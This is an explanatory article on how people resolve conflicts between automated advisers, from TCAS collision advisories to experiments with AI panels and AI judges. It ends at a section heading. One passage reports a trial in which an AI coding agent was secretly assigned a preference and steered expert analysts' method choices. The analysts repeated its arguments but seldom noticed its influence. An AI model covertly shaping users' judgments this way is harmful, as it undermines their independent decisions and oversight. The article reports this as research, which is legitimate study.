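Pilots must now follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from BAZL, the Swiss civil aviation office. Under guidance from IATA, the airlines' association, they must also tell the controller about any deviation and return to their assigned level once the conflict is over. Following the advisory keeps the two aircraft's paired instructions compatible, though in most other settings following a machine this readily could look like automation bias.

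Whether pilots comply is another matter. For the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They compared each aircraft's vertical speed with what its first advisory required:

| Time after advisory | Advisories assessed | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
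|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of controllers and pilots repeated the eight-second figures as an alarming trend. Those figures make pilots look worse than they are. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react, then accelerates as expected, needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, and so narrowly fails the test despite doing everything right. The radar data could also be off by up to four seconds.

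Many of the "opposite" responses were probably just late. Of the 348 recorded at eight seconds, 315 came after an instruction to level off, which aircraft typically receive when climbing or descending fast towards their assigned level. An aircraft that has not finished levelling off will still be moving in the wrong direction. By 12 seconds, the share of responses to these instructions that were opposite had fallen from 41–43% to 15–22%.

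Poor compliance with climb advisories is harder to excuse. Pilots followed only 22% of them at eight seconds and 21% at 12, when 16% of the aircraft were still going the wrong way. Compliance did not improve with extra time, although advisories that pilots follow well may end sooner and drop out of the later counts.

Pilots describe their own behaviour more favourably. In a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, summarised in *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said they had not followed 15% of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. Visual contact cannot be the whole explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to spot the other aircraft in time.

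Disobeying an advisory is not always as dangerous as it was at Überlingen. Both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters in the radar study, so disobeying could have disrupted a coordinated pair of advisories in about one in six. But a crew cannot tell whether the other aircraft has received an advisory, and has no time to find out.

### Why pilots act on their own judgment

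Pilots were already not following some advisories in simulators in the 1990s. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) studied what pilots did when two aircraft were landing in cloud on neighbouring runways and one strayed towards the other. The conflict was between an automated alert and the pilot's own reading of a traffic display.

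In an early experiment, airline pilots who saw a TCAS instruction failed to reach the commanded vertical speed in 40% of cases, and near-collisions were more common in those cases than when pilots reached it. When pilots could not see the instructions, only 25% of their reactions would have satisfied TCAS, so the instructions changed behaviour considerably. However, many pilots turned away from the intruder and may have thought that this made a climb or descent unnecessary.

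To find out what people do without an alert, Pritchett and Hansman had 19 people watch a traffic display and press a button when the other aircraft seemed to be straying. Only two were airline pilots, and 11 had no flying experience. They judged by distance, pressing the button when the other aircraft was on average 1,346 feet to the side, however fast it was approaching. When it was approaching quickly, 42% of their reactions came too late for any of six escape manoeuvres to work, so a good alert has to account for speed as well as distance.

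Pritchett and Hansman then tested whether a display that showed the reasons for an alert would lead people to conform to it. Twelve people, none of them airline crew, each completed 36 runs. Some alerts followed a simple rule and went off when the other aircraft entered a fixed strip between the two flight paths. Others followed a better rule from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based on the probability of a collision. The display showed the boundary for one of the rules or for neither, and the participants could use their own judgment.

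With the MIT alerts, people reacted quickest when the display showed the MIT boundary and furthest from the alert when it showed the fixed strip. These differences were not statistically significant, but Pritchett's follow-up, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, found the same pattern with 45 people who completed 45 runs each, and there the differences were significant. It is less clear that people had adopted the reasoning behind the MIT rule. They usually reacted after both rules had been triggered, so anything that made them react earlier would also have brought them closer to the MIT alert.

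Later evidence is less encouraging for display design. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, put airline pilots in a simulator with a full version of TCAS and an air traffic controller, and urged them to use their best judgment. The pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Changes to the traffic display did not significantly affect compliance, but a training programme improved it.

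### When two alerting systems conflict

A conflict can also arise between two automated systems that monitor the same hazard. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) models this problem, in which the systems indicate different levels of threat or suggest different actions. Song's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems*, identifies sensor errors and differences in the systems' logic as the two main causes.

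Suppose system A alerts when another aircraft is less than 30 seconds away, and system B alerts when it is less than two nautical miles away. If the aircraft are closing at 480 knots, A alerts at four miles and B follows 15 seconds later. At 120 knots, B alerts first and A follows 30 seconds later. At 240 knots they alert together, but if B's sensor overestimates distance by 10%, B alerts about three seconds late. In this example, the difference in logic can cause a much longer disagreement than the sensor error does.

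A pilot who knows both thresholds can explain those gaps and need not distrust either system. Other conflicts are more confusing. Suppose the aircraft are closing at 300 knots, so A alerts at 2.5 miles. At 2.1 miles the other aircraft turns, and the closing speed drops to 60 knots. The time to collision jumps to about two minutes, so A cancels its alert. Six seconds later, the distance falls below two miles and B starts an alert. A now indicates that the danger has passed, while B indicates that it has begun. In *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems*, Kuchar (1998) is particularly concerned about such opposing trends because the pilot has to work out which one is correct.

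Kuchar's real example is a pair of systems that warn of high ground, the Ground Proximity Warning System (GPWS) and a newer, enhanced version that uses different sensor information. Designers intended the enhanced system to alert first, and pilots learn to expect this, so an early alert from it alone is not a sign of a fault. But an error in its terrain database could make the older system alert first, and the pilot might then not fully trust the warning. The newer system's display could also show threatening ground while the older system stayed silent, leaving the pilot to decide which to believe.

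The most dangerous conflict occurs when one system commands a climb and the other a descent. Designers can try to prevent this by switching one system off during certain phases of flight, assigning each system different aircraft to monitor, or allowing only one system to issue commands. Song worked out which manoeuvres a proposed traffic system could recommend without contradicting TCAS. If a conflict remains possible, a fixed rule can settle it in advance. The Tupolev's manual, for example, gave GPWS warnings priority over TCAS advisories.

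### What a fixed rule costs

Before Überlingen, Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, considered requiring pilots to obey alerts. They objected that this would turn the pilot into an "un-informed control actuator", slow the pilot's reactions and waste any information the pilot had that the system lacked. They preferred displays that explained the alert, but conceded that some systems might be too complex to explain quickly. They also recognised that the combined performance of pilot and machine is harder to predict when pilots make their own decisions.

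For TCAS, that loss of predictability matters more than their objections. A crew that ignores its advisory because it has better information than TCAS can still cause a collision, since the other crew will be following the paired advisory. The argument is weaker for warnings that involve only one aircraft, such as terrain warnings, because no other aircraft depends on the crew responding predictably.

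Crews who consistently follow TCAS will also follow it when it is wrong. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so it may direct a crew towards one. At Überlingen, the BFU found that the Boeing's pilots had reacted correctly to their advisory, but following it took them into the Tupolev's path. The TCAS software on both aircraft could reverse an advisory if the situation changed, but the advisories remained "descend" for the Boeing and "climb" for the Tupolev even though both were descending with less than 100 feet between them. Crews have no later chance to correct such an error, unlike an examination board that can correct a wrong mark on appeal.

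Better compliance would not remove these errors, and automating the response can create new ones. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly an advisory using the autopilot or the flight director, which shows the pilot what movements to make. When Pritchett and Fleming tested an automatic response in their simulator, full compliance rose overall, but compliance fell sharply for advisories that required a climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

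## Experiments with several AI advisers

In a cockpit or a clinic, researchers usually see only the final decision and cannot tell what the person would have decided without the machine. Laboratory experiments can record the person's decision both before and after seeing the machine's advice. They can also show many people the same conflict between AI systems and count how often participants reach the right answer. Most participants so far have been members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a small fee, and experts may behave differently.

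### The judge-adviser design

Psychologists who study advice often use a design called the judge-adviser system. The participant, or judge, answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then answers again. Researchers compare the judge's two answers to see what the judge changed after seeing the advice.

The useful cases are those in which the judge and the adviser disagree at first. If the question has only two possible answers, one of them must be right. Researchers can then calculate the adoption rate, which is how often the judge switches to correct advice, and the retention rate, which is how often the judge keeps a correct initial answer.

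Neither rate alone shows how well a judge can tell good advice from bad. A judge who always follows the advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a retention rate of 0%, and a judge who ignores all advice has the reverse. A judge who switches at random in 70% of disagreements has rates of 70% and 30%. The two rates add up to 100% for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right. A total above 100% shows some ability to tell the difference, and a perfect judge reaches 200%.

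The judge has already taken a side and so is not a neutral arbiter. When there are several AI advisers instead of one, their advice may conflict with each other's as well as with the judge's view.

### Lay people with panels of models

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used this design with 348 lay people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a Florida defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Their first answers were right 64% of the time.

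The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions. Each tree was right in 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but they made mistakes on different cases, which is an example of predictive multiplicity. A language model turned the reasons for each prediction into a short explanation. Of the participants, 260 saw advice from one, three or five models. The other 88 saw a panel of three with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These human features did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

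Advice from three models improved accuracy more than advice from one model in two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. The number of models made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five models were not significantly better than one in any task.

A simple majority vote might have done better. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three models and 84% with five. The real figures were probably lower, since all the models learnt from the same 500 cases and must have shared some mistakes.

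Under the same assumption, the reliability of a split panel's advice depends only on the margin of the vote. Each model that votes for an answer multiplies the odds of that answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each model that votes against it divides the odds by the same amount. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a 3–2 majority is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as a single model. A 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time, the same as a unanimous panel of three, and a unanimous panel of five is right 99% of the time.

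Participants responded to the splits rather differently. Each pair of figures in the next table lists the adoption rate, then the retention rate. For panels, the advice is the majority's recommendation.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 59% / 49% | 36% / 73% | 42% / 56% |
| Three models, unanimous | 90% / 21% | 54% / 42% | 59% / 32% |
| Three models, split 2–1 | 46% / 60% | 31% / 75% | 37% / 65% |
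| Five models, unanimous | 99% / 20% | 68% / 58% | 63% / 44% |
| Five models, split 4–1 | 80% / 51% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 62% |
| Five models, split 3–2 | 31% / 68% | 22% / 84% | 24% / 67% |

Participants who saw three models agree adopted correct advice 17 to 31 percentage points more often than those who saw one model, but they also gave up their own correct answers 24 to 31 points more often. The rates of adopting correct advice and keeping correct answers added up to 111%, 96% and 91% with three models, compared with 108%, 109% and 98% with one. Unanimity made people more likely to switch but no better at judging when to. The totals for five models vary more, from 85% to 131%. Unanimous panels are rarely wrong, so some of the retention rates must be based on very few cases per person.

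A single dissenter in a panel of five made participants significantly less likely to side with the majority in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. A designer might want this effect, because people who had been right at first could keep their answers. But a 4–1 majority should be about as trustworthy as a unanimous panel of three, and participants adopted its correct advice less often in all three tasks. They seem to have given the lone dissenter too much weight.

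After a 3–2 split, participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones in any task, but after a 4–1 split they improved in all three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after 3–2 splits to confusion and too much information, and participants did become less confident after close splits on income and reoffending. Alternatively, if the models share many mistakes, the majority may be barely more accurate than chance when they split 3–2, so people would lose little accuracy by ignoring it.

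### When agreement means nothing

Trusting a unanimous panel is usually sensible, because advisers who agree are more often right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people still trust agreement when it is uninformative.

In one experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria, none of them car dealers or professional appraisers, judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment as the AI's advice, and half also saw the two separate ones. The conflicting assessments therefore all came from the same model.

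The photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict for half the cars and opposite verdicts for the other half. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time in both halves. Participants saw the advice before giving any answer, so the figures below cover all their decisions, including those where they would have agreed with the AI anyway.

| Separate assessments | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
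|---|---|---|
| Agreed, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the agreement made participants more willing to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy by 9.2 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 12.5 points when it was wrong. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, overall accuracy rose by 3.8 points (0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5). The same change in behaviour would have reduced accuracy with any adviser that was right less than about 58% of the time.

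Showing participants the disagreement had almost no effect. With only two possible answers, one of the conflicting assessments always supported the combined advice and the other always opposed it, so a participant who did not know which was more reliable had little reason to trust the advice more or less. The experiment cannot show whether people would heed a disagreement that actually predicted errors. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only eight cars in each half.

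Participants would have done better by accepting all the advice. Even the group that saw the separate assessments with explanations was right only 66.9% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. Across all groups, participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

### Second opinions

An earlier set of experiments produced almost the opposite pattern. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked lay people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk whether film reviews were positive or negative. All participants saw advice from an AI that judged 15 of the 20 reviews correctly, and some also saw a second opinion from another crowd worker.

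In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions made participants less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Participants trusted the AI less when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right, but did not trust it more when a second opinion agreed.

The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same second opinions but labelled them as another AI's for some participants. The label had no significant effect on how much people relied on the main AI, which is evidence against people favouring either a human or a machine as second adviser, at least in this task. Accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups with second opinions than in a group that had none.

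Many of the second opinions were poor. The workers whom Lu and colleagues chose for their low agreement with the AI matched its answer on only 30% of reviews. They could be right either by agreeing with the AI when it was right, on at most 30% of reviews, or by disagreeing when it was wrong, on at most another 25%, so they were right at most 55% of the time. The participants did not know this, and more competent second opinions might have helped them more.

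In a third experiment, 336 people could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Among those who asked at least once, people whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI followed wrong advice less often than similar people without the option, and they did not reject more of the correct advice. People seem to have some sense of when they need help, though in this experiment choosing when to ask helped only when the second adviser rarely contradicted the AI.

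The film reviews and the used cars may have produced different results because a film reviewer's dissent was evidence that the AI had not taken into account. With the cars, the combined advice already drew on the photographs behind the dissenting assessment and had reached the opposite conclusion. This explanation is a guess, as the tasks also differed in many other ways.

### Quiz players with two AI agents

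Experts who repeatedly use the same AI systems can learn which to believe. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Before each round, a team picked two AI agents from a pool, knowing them only by nicknames. In the part of the game that resembles arbitration, the team agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

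In one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first agent answered carbon, with 93% confidence, and the second answered nitrogen, with 87%. The players had already said nitrogen, the correct answer, and kept it.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. After seeing the agents' answers, the teams were right 81.7% of the time, and they occasionally worked out an answer that neither they nor the agents had suggested. This is a much better result than in the used-car experiment, where lay participants did worse than the AI alone. Part of the reason may be that the question writers deliberately chose subjects in which people and AI systems have different strengths.

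One of the researchers, with experience of quiz tournaments, watched the recordings and noted how the teams decided whether to revise their answers. The teams relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0%, the agents' explanations in 4.4%, the agents' confidence scores in 2.2% and the agents' reputations in 2.0%. The remaining choices looked random.

Relying on their own knowledge gave the right answer 92.4% of the time, compared with only 52.3% when going by confidence scores. If the arbiter simply picks the higher score, an agent that is usually overconfident will beat a more cautious and accurate one. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and newer models may produce better confidence scores. Scores from different systems would still need a common scale before an arbiter could compare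 them.

Gor and colleagues report that relying on agreement between the agents gave the right answer every time. But they also report that when both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. The perfect score may reflect how the coder classified decisions, and it would be unwise to treat two agreeing agents as infallible.

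Teams had more trouble when the agents disagreed. They switched to a correct answer 82% of the time when both agents gave it, but only 45% of the time when just one did. Teams did worst when one agent shared their mistake and the other was right. They then failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, apparently because they took the first agent's support as confirmation.

The players improved with practice. They picked the right agent in 27.1% of the disagreements between agents at the start and 75.0% by the end. Unlike the car buyers, they could see how each agent had performed on earlier questions and adjust their trust.

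Explanations helped less than they might have because players responded to the wrong features. The best signs that an agent was right were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question in its explanation. Players, however, were more likely to choose an explanation that quoted the question or resembled it in wording. The use of specific evidence from the question was the only feature that ranked near the top both as a sign that the agent was right and as a predictor of players' choices.

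### Experts with one persuasive agent

Unlike quiz questions, many professional decisions have no agreed right answer. In October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* described a trial of such decisions with 50 professional analysts. The full paper, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describes the analysts as causal-inference practitioners, who specialise in working out what effect a policy or treatment has had.

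In an experiment described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They estimated the benefits of an advisory programme for members of a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it. This required four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue for it honestly and to back down if the data clearly favoured the other option.

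The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The trial measured one system's influence over a choice between defensible options and did not test a conflict between systems. Neither option was the correct answer, so following the agent was not a mistake, and adoption and retention rates could not be calculated. The result matters for arbitration because an arbiter who has worked through a case with one AI may have absorbed its preferences before a second AI disagrees. A natural next experiment would give each analyst two agents with opposite preferences.

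The agent's preferences may have influenced the final recommendation mainly through the choices of method. Its preference about the recommendation itself had no statistically significant effect. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

The analysts gave few signs of having noticed the agent's influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An organisation that asks arbiters why they sided with one system would therefore learn little about how far that system influenced them.

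The finding warrants some caution for two reasons. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, as KIberblick points out. And an analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a sound argument for a defensible method. The finding is still uncomfortable because a coin toss could have produced an equally successful argument for the other side.

Experts also follow an AI when it is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians could consult an AI on six written cases. Half the physicians had accurate suggestions throughout, while the others had suggestions with errors in three of the cases. Those with the faulty suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for the rest. All of them had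 taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers, so the training did not fully protect them, though it may have reduced the harm. Here too, each physician had only one AI to consult.

### An independent tie-breaker

If people are poor at deciding whether to accept advice, one remedy is a procedure that doesn't require them to decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies one such procedure, which it calls the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and that judgment is final.

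This is the strictest form of blind arbitration, unlike the open arbitration in British breast screening. It amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, in which the second person votes only if the first person and the AI disagree.

Berger and colleagues tested it on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. About 150 of them diagnosed skin cancers or lesions seen during colonoscopy. Most of the others were lay people who judged things like online reviews, news headlines, deepfake videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the answers of each possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They then compared the results with the decisions people made when shown the AI's advice.

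The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. This was because people who saw advice were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas independent tie-breakers reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the advice-takers did better, keeping their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time.

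On average, out of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21, and the first person was right and the AI wrong in 13. The next table shows how many of these 34 disputes each method would settle correctly, and includes a fixed rule for comparison.

| Who decides the dispute | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
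|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 of 34 (52%) |
| An independent tie-breaker | 71% | 47% | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| A fixed rule that the AI prevails | 100% | 0% | 21 of 34 (62%) |

On these averages, the tie-breaker beat the advice-taker but did no better than following the AI in every dispute, which requires no second person. An organisation might still choose the tie-breaker to keep people responsible for the decision, one of the reasons Berger and colleagues give for involving people. If only accuracy matters, whether to add a second person depends on how good people are at the task.

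Their formula shows why. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disputes that the second person settles correctly. In the book-review dataset, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so the formula gives 95%, better than either alone. In the hotel-review dataset, people trying to spot fake reviews were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the formula gives 69%, far worse than using the AI alone. Real errors overlap, so the benefit for book reviews would be smaller.

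The choice of tie-breaker also affects the outcome. In the five datasets that recorded the same people's decisions with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided the people into low, middle and high performers. Compared with taking AI advice, having a high performer break ties raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's ability, while having a low performer do it reduced accuracy by 1 to 3.3 points. Senior staff would therefore be a sensible choice, and they would not have to review every case, since disputes arose in 22% to 49% of them. But if the job goes to whoever is free, similar disputes may well end differently.

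These results are reconstructions, and the people whose answers were used as tie-breaking votes did not know they were settling disagreements. In practice, a tie-breaker would see only disputed cases and would soon realise that they were unusual. That might make the person more careful or change how readily they chose one answer over the other.

The advice-takers' reluctance to switch was only part of their problem. They accepted opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate ability from general willingness, expresses that ability as *d′*, the difference between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

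*d′* = −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43.

A value of 0 would mean that people could not tell good advice from bad, and a value of 1 or 2 would mean that they could do so fairly well. Encouraging people to accept more advice would raise their accuracy when the AI is better than they are, but it would not improve this figure. Explanations from the AI did not reliably improve it either. The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three, all of which involved the fake hotel reviews.

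### Answering before seeing the advice

An easier remedy is to have the arbiter commit to an answer before seeing the AI systems' recommendations. People who have already formed their own view may examine the advice more critically. A fair test would randomly assign arbiters either to answer first or to see the advice straight away. In Pesapane and colleagues' experiment with radiologists, the order made little difference.

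The judge-adviser experiments support the same conclusion, though they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Every participant in the study by Tsuchiya and Baba recorded an answer before seeing any advice. Those whose first answer was right still gave in to a unanimous but mistaken panel of three in 58% to 79% of cases. These were lay people, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial were not much more resistant. Even when they had already taken a side on which method to use, the agent's preference increased their chance of switching by 53 percentage points, according to Herdağdelen and colleagues.

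Committing to an answer early can also make people too stubborn. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with correct advice stuck to their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The quiz players behaved similarly when one of their two agents made the same mistake as they did. Someone who answers first has a position of their own to defend, and may side with whichever system agrees with it.

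The independent tie-breaker avoids both problems by answering without seeing the advice. Where that is too expensive, arbiters can record a first answer before seeing the advice. Even if this doesn't improve their decisions, it is needed to calculate adoption and retention rates, and to distinguish arbiters who already agreed with a system from those who changed their answer to match it.

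## People adjudicating between AI judges

The laboratory experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, but AI developers often have to establish the right answers as they go. They use language models, known as AI judges, to grade the answers of other models. When two AI judges disagree, or a judge contradicts the answer recorded in a dataset, a person may have to supply the final label. Researchers in this field call this adjudication.

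Developers rely on AI judges because a good answer to an open-ended question can be worded in many ways. A program that compares an answer with a reference text, phrase by phrase, marks down many good answers. Human graders do better but are slow and expensive. A language model can apply written grading instructions to millions of answers, and developers use the results to rank models, fill leaderboards and decide which answers to reward in training. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about four cents per 1,000 for JEV, a TypeSafe AI service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text.

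### How two AI judges come to disagree

One of Li and colleagues' test cases was a physics problem about how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed. One response gave the correct answer, 345 metres, after a faulty derivation, and the other gave 270 metres. GPT-6 preferred the first response with 94% confidence, and JEV preferred the second with 91% confidence. The instructions asked for both correct facts and valid reasoning, so the judges may have weighted these criteria differently.

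Ambiguous instructions explain little of the overall gap, which came mostly from JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of responses in which one response is objectively correct. When Li and colleagues told JEV to put the final answer first, its accuracy there rose only from 78.6% to 79.4%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6. JEV did worst on problems that require reasoning, such as logic puzzles. It was also easier to mislead with an elaborately written wrong answer.

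Another automated judge could settle these disputes. Li and colleagues propose a fixed rule that accepts JEV's verdict when JEV's confidence is high and otherwise uses GPT-6's. But someone first has to show that GPT-6's verdicts are reliable enough to be final. Researchers usually check a judge against the labels supplied with a benchmark, but some of those labels are wrong, so people need to examine the disagreements.

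### How stable AI judges are

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts matched its own majority verdict on the same pair. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs (76%, Cohen's kappa 0.51).

The two percentages measure different things. If 14% of a judge's runs on a pair differ from its majority verdict, two single runs agree only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The comparison between judges used majorities over 50 runs, which removes most of the random variation, so a developer who ran each judge once would probably see more disagreement between them. However, Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which makes the judges look less stable than they would on ordinary material. Setting the models' randomness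 to zero cut the share of verdicts that differed from the majority from about 14% to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 comparisons.

Both of those models were old by June 2026. In September, Li and colleagues tested newer judges by sending 48 examples twice more and by reversing the order of the two responses in every JudgeBench pair:

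| AI judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Verdicts changed on repetition | Verdicts changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 0 of 96 | 28.3% |
| JEV | 78.6% | 0 of 96 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 1 of 96 | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 2 of 96 | 8.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 0 of 96 | 0.9% |

A judge can therefore give the same verdict every time and still depend on which response comes first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same pattern in an audit of 21 judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect, repeat reliability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, but also the strongest bias toward one position.

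AI judges that give stable verdicts can still disagree with each other. GPT-6 and JEV never changed a verdict when a judgment was repeated, yet they disagreed on 69 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs.

### Arbitration without the labels or verdicts

Li and colleagues used blind arbitration to find out whether GPT-6's lead was real or came from faulty labels. From 990 cases in three benchmarks, they took all 163 in which at least one of the two judges contradicted the label. The judges disagreed with each other in 108 of these and gave the same verdict, contrary to the label, in the other 55. The researchers added 20 controls in which both judges agreed with the label.

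One member of the research team decided all 183 cases. The annotator saw the question, any source text and the candidate answers, with paired responses in shuffled order, but not the label or either judge's verdict. The annotator could use reference works, a calculator and code, but no language model. The annotator could choose one response, or answer that both were acceptable, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell.

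The protocol called for a second person to repeat the annotator's work. Instead, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 made the second set of decisions from the same material, and the team logged this as a departure. One of the paper's authors decided the 39 cases in which the model and the annotator disagreed, and the annotator's decision stood in the rest.

The final labels matched GPT-6's choice in 57 of the 69 disputed JudgeBench cases and JEV's in one. The other 11 stayed undecided. The labels matched GPT-6's choice in all 43 decided cases in reasoning, coding and mathematics, where the annotator could often check an answer by working it out. OpenAI had supplied credits for the study, but the annotator could not have knowingly favoured its model without being able to see which judge had chosen which response.

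### What the language model does to independence

Claude set none of the final labels, but its answers determined which of the annotator's decisions the author reconsidered. Different language models often share errors. If Claude tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-6, it would often agree when the annotator wrongly sided with GPT-6, leaving the mistake in place, and object when the annotator rightly sided against GPT-6, causing the author to reconsider the decision. The review would then tend to favour GPT-6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may share failings with the judges, so its agreement with the annotator does not show that the labels are independent of the judges.

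This problem is too small to overturn the JudgeBench result. The author decided only 15 of the 91 JudgeBench cases, so the annotator decided at least 42 of GPT-6's 57 wins. Even if the other 15 wins belonged to JEV, GPT-6 would still lead by 42 to 16. The final decisions also matched the benchmark's hidden labels in 57 of the 58 decided disputes, which would be unlikely if the annotator and Claude had often made the same mistake.

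The result is less secure on RewardBench, which includes many general preferences between answers. GPT-6 won by 17 to 5, with seven cases undecided. But Claude and the annotator had agreed on only 58% of the RewardBench cases (kappa 0.29), compared with 83.5% on JudgeBench (0.74). The author decided 21 of the 50 RewardBench cases. No second person decided the full set of cases blind, so these figures do not show how often two human arbiters would agree.

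### Arbitration with the models' reasons on display

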